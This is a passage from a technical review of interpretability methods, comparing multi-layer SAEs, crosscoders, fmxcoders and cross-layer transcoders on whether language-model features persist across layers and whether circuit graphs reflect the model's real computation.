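Lawson and colleagues trained a multi-layer SAE, a single dictionary for all layers, on each of five Pythia models, from Pythia-70m to Pythia-1.4b, and checked the results on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Since a feature stays in the residual stream once a layer has written it, they expected a latent to become active at some layer and remain active at later ones. Over ten million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. On an individual prompt, however, a far larger share were active at only one layer, which could differ from token to token.

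To measure this, they turned a latent's activations on one token into a probability distribution over layers:

$P(l) = \dfrac{z_l}{\sum_{l'} z_{l'}}$

Here $z_l$ is the latent's activation at layer $l$. The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent is active at a single layer and grows as its activity spreads across layers. They compared the variance for single tokens with the variance after pooling all the tokens on which the latent fires.

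If a latent is equally active at layers 4, 5 and 6 on one token and at layers 8, 9 and 10 on another, the variance in layer number is about 0.67 for each token and about 4.67 for both tokens pooled. The single-token variance is then 14% of the pooled variance. Lawson and colleagues found that this share was only about 1 to 10%. The pooled variance of individual latents was 54 to 88% of the variance over all latents together, and this percentage broadly rose with model size. Most of the spread over layers therefore comes from latents being active at different layers on different tokens.

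Lawson and colleagues point out that variance does not measure how many layers a latent is active at. A latent active only at layers 0 and 5 has a higher variance than one active at layers 2, 3 and 4. Other measures sometimes moved in the opposite direction to variance. Giving the SAE more latents lowered the average number of layers at which each was active, and that number also depended strongly on the threshold for counting a latent as active.

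A crosscoder feature's layer profile is the same on every token. Given these results, some broad profiles may be averages over short spans at different depths, which would make them wrong on most individual tokens.

But the multi-layer SAE is biased towards short spans. Each latent has the same direction at all layers, so a feature whose direction drifts may activate one latent at layer 10 and another at layer 13. The SAE also keeps only the 32 most active latents at each layer, so a feature can drop out because others have become stronger.

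Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for drift with the tuned lens, a trained linear map from each layer's activations to the last layer's coordinates. If drift had been hiding long spans, the correction should have made the measured spans longer. Activity on single tokens became only modestly more spread out across layers, and the pooled spread shrank.

### Matching latents from separate SAEs

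Researchers can also start with a separate SAE for each layer and look for the same feature in neighbouring ones. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did this for Gemma 2 2B using existing SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer. Their method pairs every latent at one layer with exactly one latent at another, choosing the pairing that minimises the total squared difference between the SAE weights, and needs no activations. Because activations grow with depth, they first multiplied each decoder vector by its latent's activation threshold to account for the difference in scale.

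As a check on the pairs, a language model rated whether the written descriptions of the two latents were about the same thing, from 1 (different) to 3 (same). Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20 of the 26-layer model being studied, the similarity declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers. Chaining the matches between neighbouring layers to link distant ones gave adequate results over short distances, but over longer distances the results diverged from direct matching, presumably because errors accumulate.

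Hardly any pairs below layer 10 had the same meaning. This may be because the SAEs there differ in sparsity, so early features are not necessarily short-lived. On average, 141 latents are active at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, so pairing them one-to-one cannot work well. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with similar sparsity, the pairs predicted the next layer's activations significantly better.

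They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activations at layer $t$, assigned each latent's activation to its partner at layer $t+1$, and decoded the result with that layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, replacing the real activations with this output barely raised the model's prediction error. But passing on layer $t$'s own SAE reconstruction, with no matching, worked about as well at later layers and better at early ones. The test is therefore weak evidence that features persist from one layer to the next, and mostly shows that a single layer changes the residual stream very little.

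The five-layer figure also depends on descriptions that GPT-4o wrote and on the rule that every latent must have exactly one partner. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one-to-one. The later study of GPT-2 Large found features that split, merge or lose their successors. A one-to-one rule would break up such a feature's path or give it a false continuation.

### A band of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5

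Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without relying mainly on dictionaries. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds for each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, most of them words or parts of words.) They computed how a small change in the stream at layer $l$ alters the stream at the final layer, and averaged this over token positions and a thousand prompts:

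$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying $J_l$ by the matrix that turns the final stream into word scores gives the word directions.

The readouts were mostly noise in the first third of the model. From about 38% to about 92% of the model's depth they showed coherent concepts, and after that they mainly showed the next word. Gurnee and colleagues found a change at the same starting depth in a separate experiment that did not use the lens. They blended the embeddings of two country names and inserted the mixture into ordinary sentences. In early layers the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% onwards they were close to those for one country or the other, and the boundary stayed similarly sharp through the remaining layers.

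An earlier crosscoder had given some evidence of such bands. Lindsey and colleagues trained it on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, then sorted the decoder-norm profiles into four overlapping groups. One group covered the early layers of all three models and another covered their later layers. The third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models.

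The band in Sonnet 4.5 describes the word directions as a whole, and an individual concept may last for far fewer layers. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the readout at one token went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as depth increased. They also gave it lists of unrelated words. At each comma, about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 readouts somewhere in the band, but only one or two at any single layer. If those numbers are typical, each word occupies between a sixth and a third of the band. This agrees with the short single-token spans in the multi-layer SAE. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how long the same word stays at the top of the readout from token to token, which is separate from how long it persists through the layers.

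The direction for a word changes substantially with depth. At about 38% depth, it is nearly perpendicular to the fixed direction the model uses to read out that word at the end. By about 58%, the cosine similarity between the two is around 0.7. Some of the change could come from the method, which averages over many contexts and may miss content that the early layers contain.

The same comparison raises a doubt about the tuned-lens check on the multi-layer SAE. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the linear part of the tuned lens does almost nothing, and the lens's better predictions come from a constant offset. If the tuned lenses for the Pythia models behave similarly, they would not have corrected drift in the early layers.

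Gurnee and colleagues also found signs of amplification. They fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and divided the length of its output by the length for random directions. Within the band, this ratio rose to about 10 for word directions, while it stayed near 1 throughout for the output directions of individual neurons. The strong response to word directions is consistent with an amplification chain, but the ratio doesn't depend on the direction of the output, so the MLPs could equally be computing new features from the word. Gurnee and colleagues call the measure approximate, because an MLP's response to a direction can depend on what else is in the stream.

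The word directions account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations at any layer. Features for syntax and other bookkeeping lie mostly outside these directions, so the band may not apply to those features.

### What correlation across layers can show

Recorded activations can show where a feature is readable and by what depth the network has computed it. For example, if a probe detects harmful requests at layer 10, that layer or an earlier one must have computed the information. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a change in a feature's strength or direction also proves that some layer has written to that feature.

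Such records cannot easily distinguish joint construction from amplification. Suppose layers 10 and 11 each write $2s$ units along $d$, where $s$ is the strength of the evidence in a prompt that the request is harmful. Layer 11 might be reading the same words as layer 10 (joint construction) or copying what layer 10 wrote (amplification), and the activations would be identical on every prompt in both cases.

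The two cases differ only when layer 10 deviates from its usual behaviour. Suppose that on some prompt it writes $2s + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is an accidental deviation. An amplifying layer 11 would copy the deviation and also write $2s + \epsilon$, while an independent one would still write $2s$. With enough natural text, one could check whether the deviations at the two layers are correlated.

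Comparing deviations at layers 10 and 11 may not show whether layer 11 reads layer 10's output. A deviation at layer 10 may come from an earlier feature that layer 11 also reads, so the deviations could match even if layer 11 doesn't read layer 10's output. A crosscoder also discards much of the relevant variation, because a deviation at only one layer ends up mostly in the reconstruction error or in another latent. A researcher can avoid both problems by changing layer 10's output by a known amount and measuring what layer 11 then writes.

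## Does a crosscoder feature depend on more than one layer?

Crosscoder latents might take nearly all their information from a single layer, despite their broad decoder profiles. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues tested this in *fmxcoders* by hiding one layer at a time from a trained crosscoder and measuring how much each latent's activation changed.

### Norm coherence and functional coherence

Demou and colleagues compare two measures of how evenly a latent uses the layers. Both run from 1, when only one layer counts, to the number of layers $L$, when all count equally. Norm coherence uses the decoder. If $n_l$ is the length of the latent's decoder vector at layer $l$, then

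$c^{\mathrm{n}} = \dfrac{\sum_l n_l}{\max_l n_l}$

Functional coherence uses the activation. Let $z$ be the latent's activation on a token, and $z^{(l)}$ its activation after the experimenter replaces layer $l$'s vector with zeros in the crosscoder's input. The latent's sensitivity to layer $l$ is the average relative change:

$S_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\dfrac{z - z^{(l)}}{z + \epsilon}\right|\right], \qquad c^{\mathrm{f}} = \dfrac{\sum_l S_l}{\max_l S_l}$

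The constant $\epsilon$, set to $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

Suppose a latent covers eight layers, with decoder lengths of 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Its norm coherence, the sum of these lengths divided by the largest, is 7.2. On a typical token, zeroing the layers one at a time reduces the latent's activation by 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 0% and 0%. These add up to 100%, and the largest is 50%, so the functional coherence is 2. The latent writes almost evenly to all eight layers, but half of its activation comes from one.

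When the layers' contributions are all positive and add up to the activation, functional coherence equals 1 divided by the largest layer's share. A value of 2 doesn't mean that a latent reads exactly two layers, since six contribute in this example.

### Results on four language models

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with about 64 active per token, and covered the residual stream after each of eight consecutive middle layers, such as layers 9 to 16 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. They then measured functional coherence on 10 million tokens not used in training.

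The paper plots the full distributions for Pythia-410M, where average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8 but average functional coherence was about 2. It concludes that standard crosscoders mostly learn latents that depend on one or two layers, and that decoder norms hide this.

They blame two aspects of the design. A standard crosscoder has separate weights for every layer, so nothing in training ties a latent's behaviour at layer 9 to its behaviour at layer 10. The loss also doesn't penalise a latent for relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder (factorized masked crosscoder), changes both. It builds the encoder weights from three smaller arrays, one for the dimensions of the residual stream, one for the latents and one for the layers:

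$E_{j,i,l} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j B_i C_l)$

$E_{j,i,l}$ is the weight with which latent $i$ reads dimension $j$ at layer $l$, and $A_j$, $B_i$ and $C_l$ are small matrices. All latents share the matrices $C_l$, so their layer profiles come from a common set of patterns. The decoder has the same structure.

The other change, random masking, sets each layer's input to zero with probability $p$, usually 5%, on each training token, while the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. A latent that reads only one layer can't activate when that layer is masked, so the reconstruction gets worse. Shared weights and masking together roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither raised it alone.

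Demou and colleagues also tested the quality of the latents. For six text classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a passage, they picked the single latent that best separated the classes on training examples and computed its F1 score on new ones. F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100. They also showed GPT-4o-mini the tokens that activated each latent most strongly and asked it to rate whether the tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as being digits.

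| Model | F1, SAE | F1, standard crosscoder | F1, shared weights | F1, shared weights and masking | Semantic latents, standard crosscoder | Semantic latents, shared weights and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 405 | 3,319 |

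The standard crosscoder did worse than SAEs on three of the four models, and both fmxcoders did better than SAEs on all four. The number of semantic latents rose 3- to 13-fold. Surface latents also increased on every model except Gemma 2 2B, because GPT-4o-mini could clearly classify more of the latents. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at telling the two kinds apart.

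In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for verbs of advocacy such as "lobbying" and "pleaded" had a functional coherence of 7.1, while latents for digits and closing brackets had 1.0. Their norm coherences were all between 5.5 and 7.4. These examples, taken from the two ends of the functional coherence range, suggest that latents for abstract concepts read more layers, perhaps because a digit is easy to recognise at any one layer while a concept is easier to recognise by combining several noisy readings.

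However, the fmxcoder without masking had the best classification scores, and its functional coherence stayed at about 2. In a separate set of runs on Pythia-410M, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 doubled functional coherence to about 4 but lowered the average F1 by up to 14 points. The shared weights therefore improved classification, while making latents read more layers worsened it. The counts of semantic latents don't show which change helped, because they compare only the standard crosscoder and the version with both shared weights and masking.

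The standard crosscoder may also have been a weak baseline. It could in principle have learned any weights that an fmxcoder can construct, yet on Gemma 2 2B its mean squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.03 for the fmxcoder without masking. This suggests a problem with training rather than a limit on what the standard design can represent, and a better-trained standard crosscoder might have a different functional coherence. Demou and colleagues trained each variant in their main comparison only once per model, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

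### What hiding a layer measures

The experiment removes a layer from the crosscoder's input after the network has run, so the activations at the other seven layers don't change. Functional coherence therefore describes which layers the encoder reads, and can't show whether layer 11 of the network depends on layer 10's output.

In a weakly causal crosscoder or a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer by design. Its functional coherence is therefore 1, even if it writes to sixteen layers and the feature is present at all of them.

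A standard crosscoder can learn the same arrangement in training. The invented harmful-request feature has readings of 2, 4 and 6 along $d$ at layers 10, 11 and 12. An encoder that reads $d$ at all three layers gives an activation of 12 and a functional coherence of 2 out of a possible 3. An encoder that reads $2d$ at layer 12 and ignores the other two layers also gives an activation of 12, but its functional coherence is 1, even though the network is the same. If the two latents have the same decoder vectors, their reconstruction error and sparsity penalty are equal as long as the three readings keep the same proportions, so the loss is the same for both encoders.

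Noise and interference in real readings differ between layers, so an encoder can often detect a feature better by combining layers. The low scores suggest that for most latents the improvement was too small, or that training failed to find it. The scores are evidence against the idea that crosscoder latents typically detect a feature by adding up weak signals from many layers. But they are compatible with features that persist through many layers, because each layer then has nearly the same information and the encoder needs to read only one.

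### Zeros are unusual inputs

The residual stream of a working network is never a vector of zeros, so a standard crosscoder is never trained on such an input. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for removed components, setting activations to zero usually takes a network outside its normal range unless its training involved dropping layers. The same concern applies to a crosscoder. The masked fmxcoder was trained with zeroed layers. With $p$ at 5% and eight layers, at least one layer is zero on about a third of its training tokens. Because the test uses this kind of input, the comparison between the two is uneven.

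Zeroing a layer can also make it look more important than it is. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives the example of a probe that relies on a component of the activations that is large on every input and so acts as a constant offset. Zeroing that component does a lot of damage, even though it has no information about the input. The same could happen with a crosscoder. Suppose a latent for harmful requests takes 1 unit from each of eight layers. At one of these layers, the stream also has a constant 4 units along the encoder's direction, which the encoder's bias of $-4$ cancels. The activation on a harmful request is $8 + 4 - 4 = 8$. Zeroing any other layer lowers it to 7, a drop of one eighth, but zeroing the layer with the constant lowers it to 3, a drop of five eighths. The functional coherence is then $12/5 = 2.4$, although the latent takes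 equal amounts of information from all eight layers.

A negative bias can also raise the measure. In the earlier example, where the layers contributed 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, a bias of $-9$ would leave an activation of 1. Removing any one of the four largest contributions would then switch the latent off, and the functional coherence would be 5 instead of 2, even though the encoder vectors are the same.

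The denominator also causes trouble, because the definition averages over all tokens, including those on which the latent is inactive and $z$ is zero. If zeroing a layer turns the latent on, with an activation of 1, that token's relative change is $1/10^{-8}$, or 100 million. In an average over 10 million tokens, this one token adds 10 to $S_l$. The average latent is active on only about 0.4% of tokens, so ordinary drops in activation add at most about 0.004. Unless the average covers only tokens on which the latent was already active, a few tokens like this would determine the result.

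Replacing a layer's vector with its average over many tokens would avoid the constant-offset problem, because it removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). In the example with the constant 4 units, if harmful requests are rare, each layer would then change the activation by about one eighth, and the functional coherence would be close to 8. Another option is to substitute the layer's vector from a different token, which *The Hydra Effect* considers probably the most principled choice because the substitute occurs naturally. Not every unusual input leads to a wrong conclusion, but repeating the measurement with either substitute would show how much of the low functional coherence comes from the zeros.

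### How the training objective affects the spread

Masking rewards latents for reading several layers, so latents trained with it unsurprisingly do so. A masked latent with a functional coherence of 7 does show that its feature can be read from most of the eight layers, since the encoder couldn't otherwise use them. But this is weak evidence that several layers build the feature together, just as accurate probes at many layers would be.

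The high norm coherence also depends on the training objective. The main loss of Demou and colleagues does not penalize decoder length, while the summed penalty of Lindsey and colleagues should lead to lower norm coherence on the same network. The contrast between 7 and 2 therefore comes from one kind of crosscoder, and the gap might be smaller in crosscoders trained with the summed penalty.

The summed penalty also distorts a feature's contributions, shrinking them and setting small ones to zero. If a feature's true reading at one layer is $r$ and the latent contributes $c$ there, then with the latent's activation held fixed, training minimises $(r - c)^2 + \lambda c$ at that layer. The best contribution is $c = r - \lambda/2$, or zero if $r$ is below $\lambda/2$. With a deliberately large $\lambda = 5$, the harmful-request readings of 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 1.5 and 3.5. The feature then appears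 to start at layer 11, although it actually starts at layer 10.

### The same artefacts in comparisons of two models

Researchers have studied this distortion most closely in crosscoders that compare two models, such as a pretrained model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. These crosscoders read the same layer in both models, and each latent has one decoder vector per model instead of one per layer. The mathematics is the same, and whether a latent belongs to one model or both corresponds to whether it belongs to one layer or several.

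Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its pretrained version. The latents' decoder lengths fell into three clear groups, one for latents exclusive to each model and one for latents shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, most of which the researchers couldn't immediately interpret.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the summed penalty makes many latents look exclusive to one model when they aren't. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 and identified two causes. In complete shrinkage, a feature is weaker in the pretrained model than in the chat model, and the penalty pushes its pretrained decoder vector to zero. In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate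 latents for a feature that both models have. Merging these latents wouldn't lower the summed penalty, so the loss doesn't favor a shared one.

To detect these cases, they took each latent that appeared to belong only to the chat model and asked how well its chat direction explained the pretrained model's activations. They found the best scaling factor:

$\beta^{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\| \beta\, z(x)\, d^{\mathrm{chat}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) \right\|^2$

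Here $d^{\mathrm{chat}}$ is the latent's decoder vector for the chat model and $h^{\mathrm{base}}(x)$ is the pretrained model's activation on input $x$. Dividing $\beta^{\mathrm{base}}$ by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both have equally. The researchers also computed the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations, to detect decoupled features, and for its errors, to detect shrunken ones. Of the 3,176 latents that appeared to belong only to the chat model in the crosscoder with summed norms, most failed this test.

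A crosscoder that keeps only the most active latents in each batch, ranked by activation times summed decoder length, largely avoided both problems. To check this, Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the pretrained model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. In this crosscoder, the half of the latents ranked most chat-specific by decoder length closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with summed norms, ranking by decoder length didn't identify the latents that closed more of the gap, but ranking by the scaling test did.

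Their test would also work for layers. One could fit a latent's activation to the residual stream at a layer where its decoder vector is zero, allowing for a change of direction, and see whether the activation explains any of the variance there. This would check where the feature is present, while functional coherence checks which layers the encoder reads from.

There is also an opposite bias. Minder and colleagues note that when a dictionary keeps only a fixed number of latents, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models is preferred to one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The advantage is larger with eight layers, where a reduction of only 0.2 at each layer totals 1.6. A crosscoder with limited capacity may therefore favour latents that cover many layers and neglect features that exist at only one.

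Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report a related effect in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Anthropic, 2025). Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The researchers reproduced this in artificial data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. They think that when latents are scarce, most become shared, because a shared latent reduces the error in both models. An exclusive latent then has to represent several features at once to reduce the error enough to be included. The exclusive latents became easier to interpret when the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and gave those a much lower penalty. The researchers caution that exclusive latents may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than in how the models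 compute.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserved some latents for each model. On artificial data, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also wrongly labelled more latents as exclusive. Like masking, it builds the property researchers are looking for into the dictionary. For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder's weights. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. Another language model then rated how similar the resulting behaviour was. Latents from the reserved groups failed to transfer more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

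## Circuits drawn with cross-layer transcoders and whether the model uses them

Tests on a crosscoder's inputs and weights cannot show whether one layer of the network uses what an earlier layer wrote. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) come closer to showing this, because Ameisen and colleagues designed them for drawing circuits. A circuit here is a graph of the latents that contribute to a particular output and their effects on each other. If such a graph matched the model's own steps, it would show whether several layers build a feature jointly or pass it along a chain. CLT graphs have fewer steps than graphs from per-layer transcoders (PLTs), but this may be partly because they leave out steps that the model takes.

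### From a dictionary to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues start from the replacement model, a copy of the network in which the CLT's predictions replace all the MLP outputs while attention works as usual. The CLT's errors at one layer change its inputs at the next, so it has to process inputs unlike those it was trained on. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million latents, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, they tested only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence.

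Explaining one specific answer requires a closer match to the original model, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (numbers that rescale the stream before a component reads it) from the original model's run on that prompt. It also adds each MLP prediction's error back to that prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that, with these changes, the local replacement model can match the original model's activations on the prompt exactly.

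The local replacement model's exact match with the original model does not show that the dictionary is accurate. A CLT that predicted zero at every layer would match too, because the corrections would supply each MLP's entire output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and differs from it further away.

From this model they compute the attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents at each token position, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the corrections (which they call error nodes) and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

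$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of $s$ adds to the input of $t$. Because attention and normalisation stay fixed, these contributions add up to the total input of $t$. When both latents are at the same token position, the direct part of $w_{s \to t}$ is

$\left(\sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} d_s^{\,l}\right) \cdot e_t$

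where $d_s^{\,l}$ is the decoder vector of $s$ for the MLP at layer $l$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. A single edge therefore stands for everything that $s$ writes between its own layer and that of $t$. Suppose a harmful-request latent at layer 10 writes 2 units along $d$ into the predictions for layers 10, 11 and 12, and a refusal latent at layer 13 reads $d$. The CLT graph has one edge between them, with weight 6. PLTs would need three harmful-request latents, each with an edge of weight 2 to the refusal latent, and there would be further edges among the three if the later ones read $d$ as well.

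The method extends an earlier one that *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced, which used per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 2 2B completes the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph contains a path from Dallas to latents for Texas and then to latents that promote the answer Austin, as well as edges that go straight from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to use both routes at once.

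An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lower the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

The graph still has two kinds of gap. First, it takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from latents for "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that name. Second, error nodes have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords. Nearly all the nodes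 on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal latents got their input.

### What the scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues used three scores to compare graphs from CLTs and PLTs, with 10 million latents of each kind. All three rely on a measure of influence. They replace every edge weight by its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the entries of $A^k$ give the influence of one node on another through paths of $k$ edges, and the total influence is

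$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$

For example, if a token supplies 75% of the input to a latent and that latent supplies 80% of the input to the output, the token's influence through this path is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

The average path length is the average number of edges on paths from the input tokens to the output, with each path weighted by its influence. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. It therefore gives partial credit for nodes whose input comes partly from errors.

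The CLT's graphs had shorter paths and higher scores than the PLTs' graphs on average over a set of ordinary text prompts. The table instead shows single example graphs, with path lengths from a prompt about capital cities and the two scores from a different prompt.

| Score | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

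The CLT improves the replacement score much more than the completeness score, and a rough calculation shows how the two gains can be related. Suppose that every node on a path of $k$ edges gets a share $c$ of its input from latents or tokens. The completeness score is then $c$ whatever the length of the path, while the replacement score is $c^k$, because errors reduce the remaining share at each step. With the figures in the table, $0.80^{2.3}$ is about 0.60 for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40 for the PLTs, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. The close agreement is partly luck, because the path lengths come from another prompt and real graphs contain many interconnected paths. Still, the calculation shows that shorter paths alone can raise the replacement score a good deal, even if the CLT accounts for each step hardly better than the PLTs do. The replacement score also rises if a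 CLT shortens its paths by skipping steps that the model takes.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found the same advantage when they trained both kinds of dictionary on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The CLTs had higher replacement scores even when the PLTs had about as many parameters, though the PLTs were not dramatically worse. Their results also show that a replacement model can imitate the original more closely and still get a lower replacement score. When they trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to GPT-2's, the KL divergence between the two distributions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

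In image models the two designs are harder to separate. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced the MLPs of a vision transformer with each design and measured how well the model still classified images. With either design, accuracy stayed close to the original when only late layers were replaced, and fell when every layer was replaced at every token. The study continued with CLTs because only they give explicit contributions from one layer to later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also uses CLTs, on the grounds that they make attribution graphs less redundant. Neither reason is evidence about whether the model computes in the same steps as the CLT.

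### The Copenhagen chain

Much of the shortening comes from amplification. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the PLTs' seven-step path with latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with the shorter path, nobody has to group the seven latents by hand. It also lowers the risk of what they call chain-breaking, where a dictionary lacks the latent for one link and the path back to the input ends there.

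They warned that the CLT graph leaves out the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark latents, which the model may use. But the PLT graph doesn't settle whether the model uses it. For example, the MLP at layer 5 might respond to the word "Copenhagen" itself, just after layer 4 has written a Copenhagen feature to the stream. The word and the feature always occur together, so a PLT latent at layer 5 can predict the MLP's output by reading either. If training settles on the feature from layer 4, the graph will include a link that the model lacks. The seven steps could therefore be layers jointly building one feature, which appears as amplification in the PLT graph, or they could be real amplification, which appears as a single feature in the CLT graph.

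### A network with known steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which grew out of a one-week research sprint, avoids this uncertainty by using a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

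$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$

$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If the signs are the other way round, $f = 1$ and $e = 0$, and if $a = b$, both are 0. The sum $e + f$ is therefore 1 exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ, and $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has a single neuron:

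$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$

This equals 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. The network takes two steps, and the second depends on the result of the first.

The researchers trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The second-layer PLT learned to read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and became active only when the answer was true, as the real neuron does. The CLT never activated a second-layer latent, and instead used eight first-layer latents to reconstruct the outputs of both layers. Four of them each detect one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and write the correct intermediate values and $i$ at once. The other four detect that one of the pairs is equal and set the matching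 intermediate values to zero.

It is easy to see how one step can be enough. The function

$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$

equals 1 when $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. Three more functions of this form, with some of the signs reversed, cover the remaining true cases. The loss favours this solution because the CLT needs active first-layer latents anyway to predict $e$ to $h$. A second decoder vector for a latent that is already active adds little to the penalty (the reason lies in how the penalty combines decoder norms), while a second-layer latent would add a full unit of activity.

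Removing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from what the second layer reads makes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ on every input, so the network always answers false. In the CLT's circuit, the same removal would change nothing, because the first-layer latents write $i$ directly. Someone who trusted the CLT would conclude that the two layers contribute to one feature in parallel, as in cross-layer superposition, when the second layer actually depends entirely on the first.

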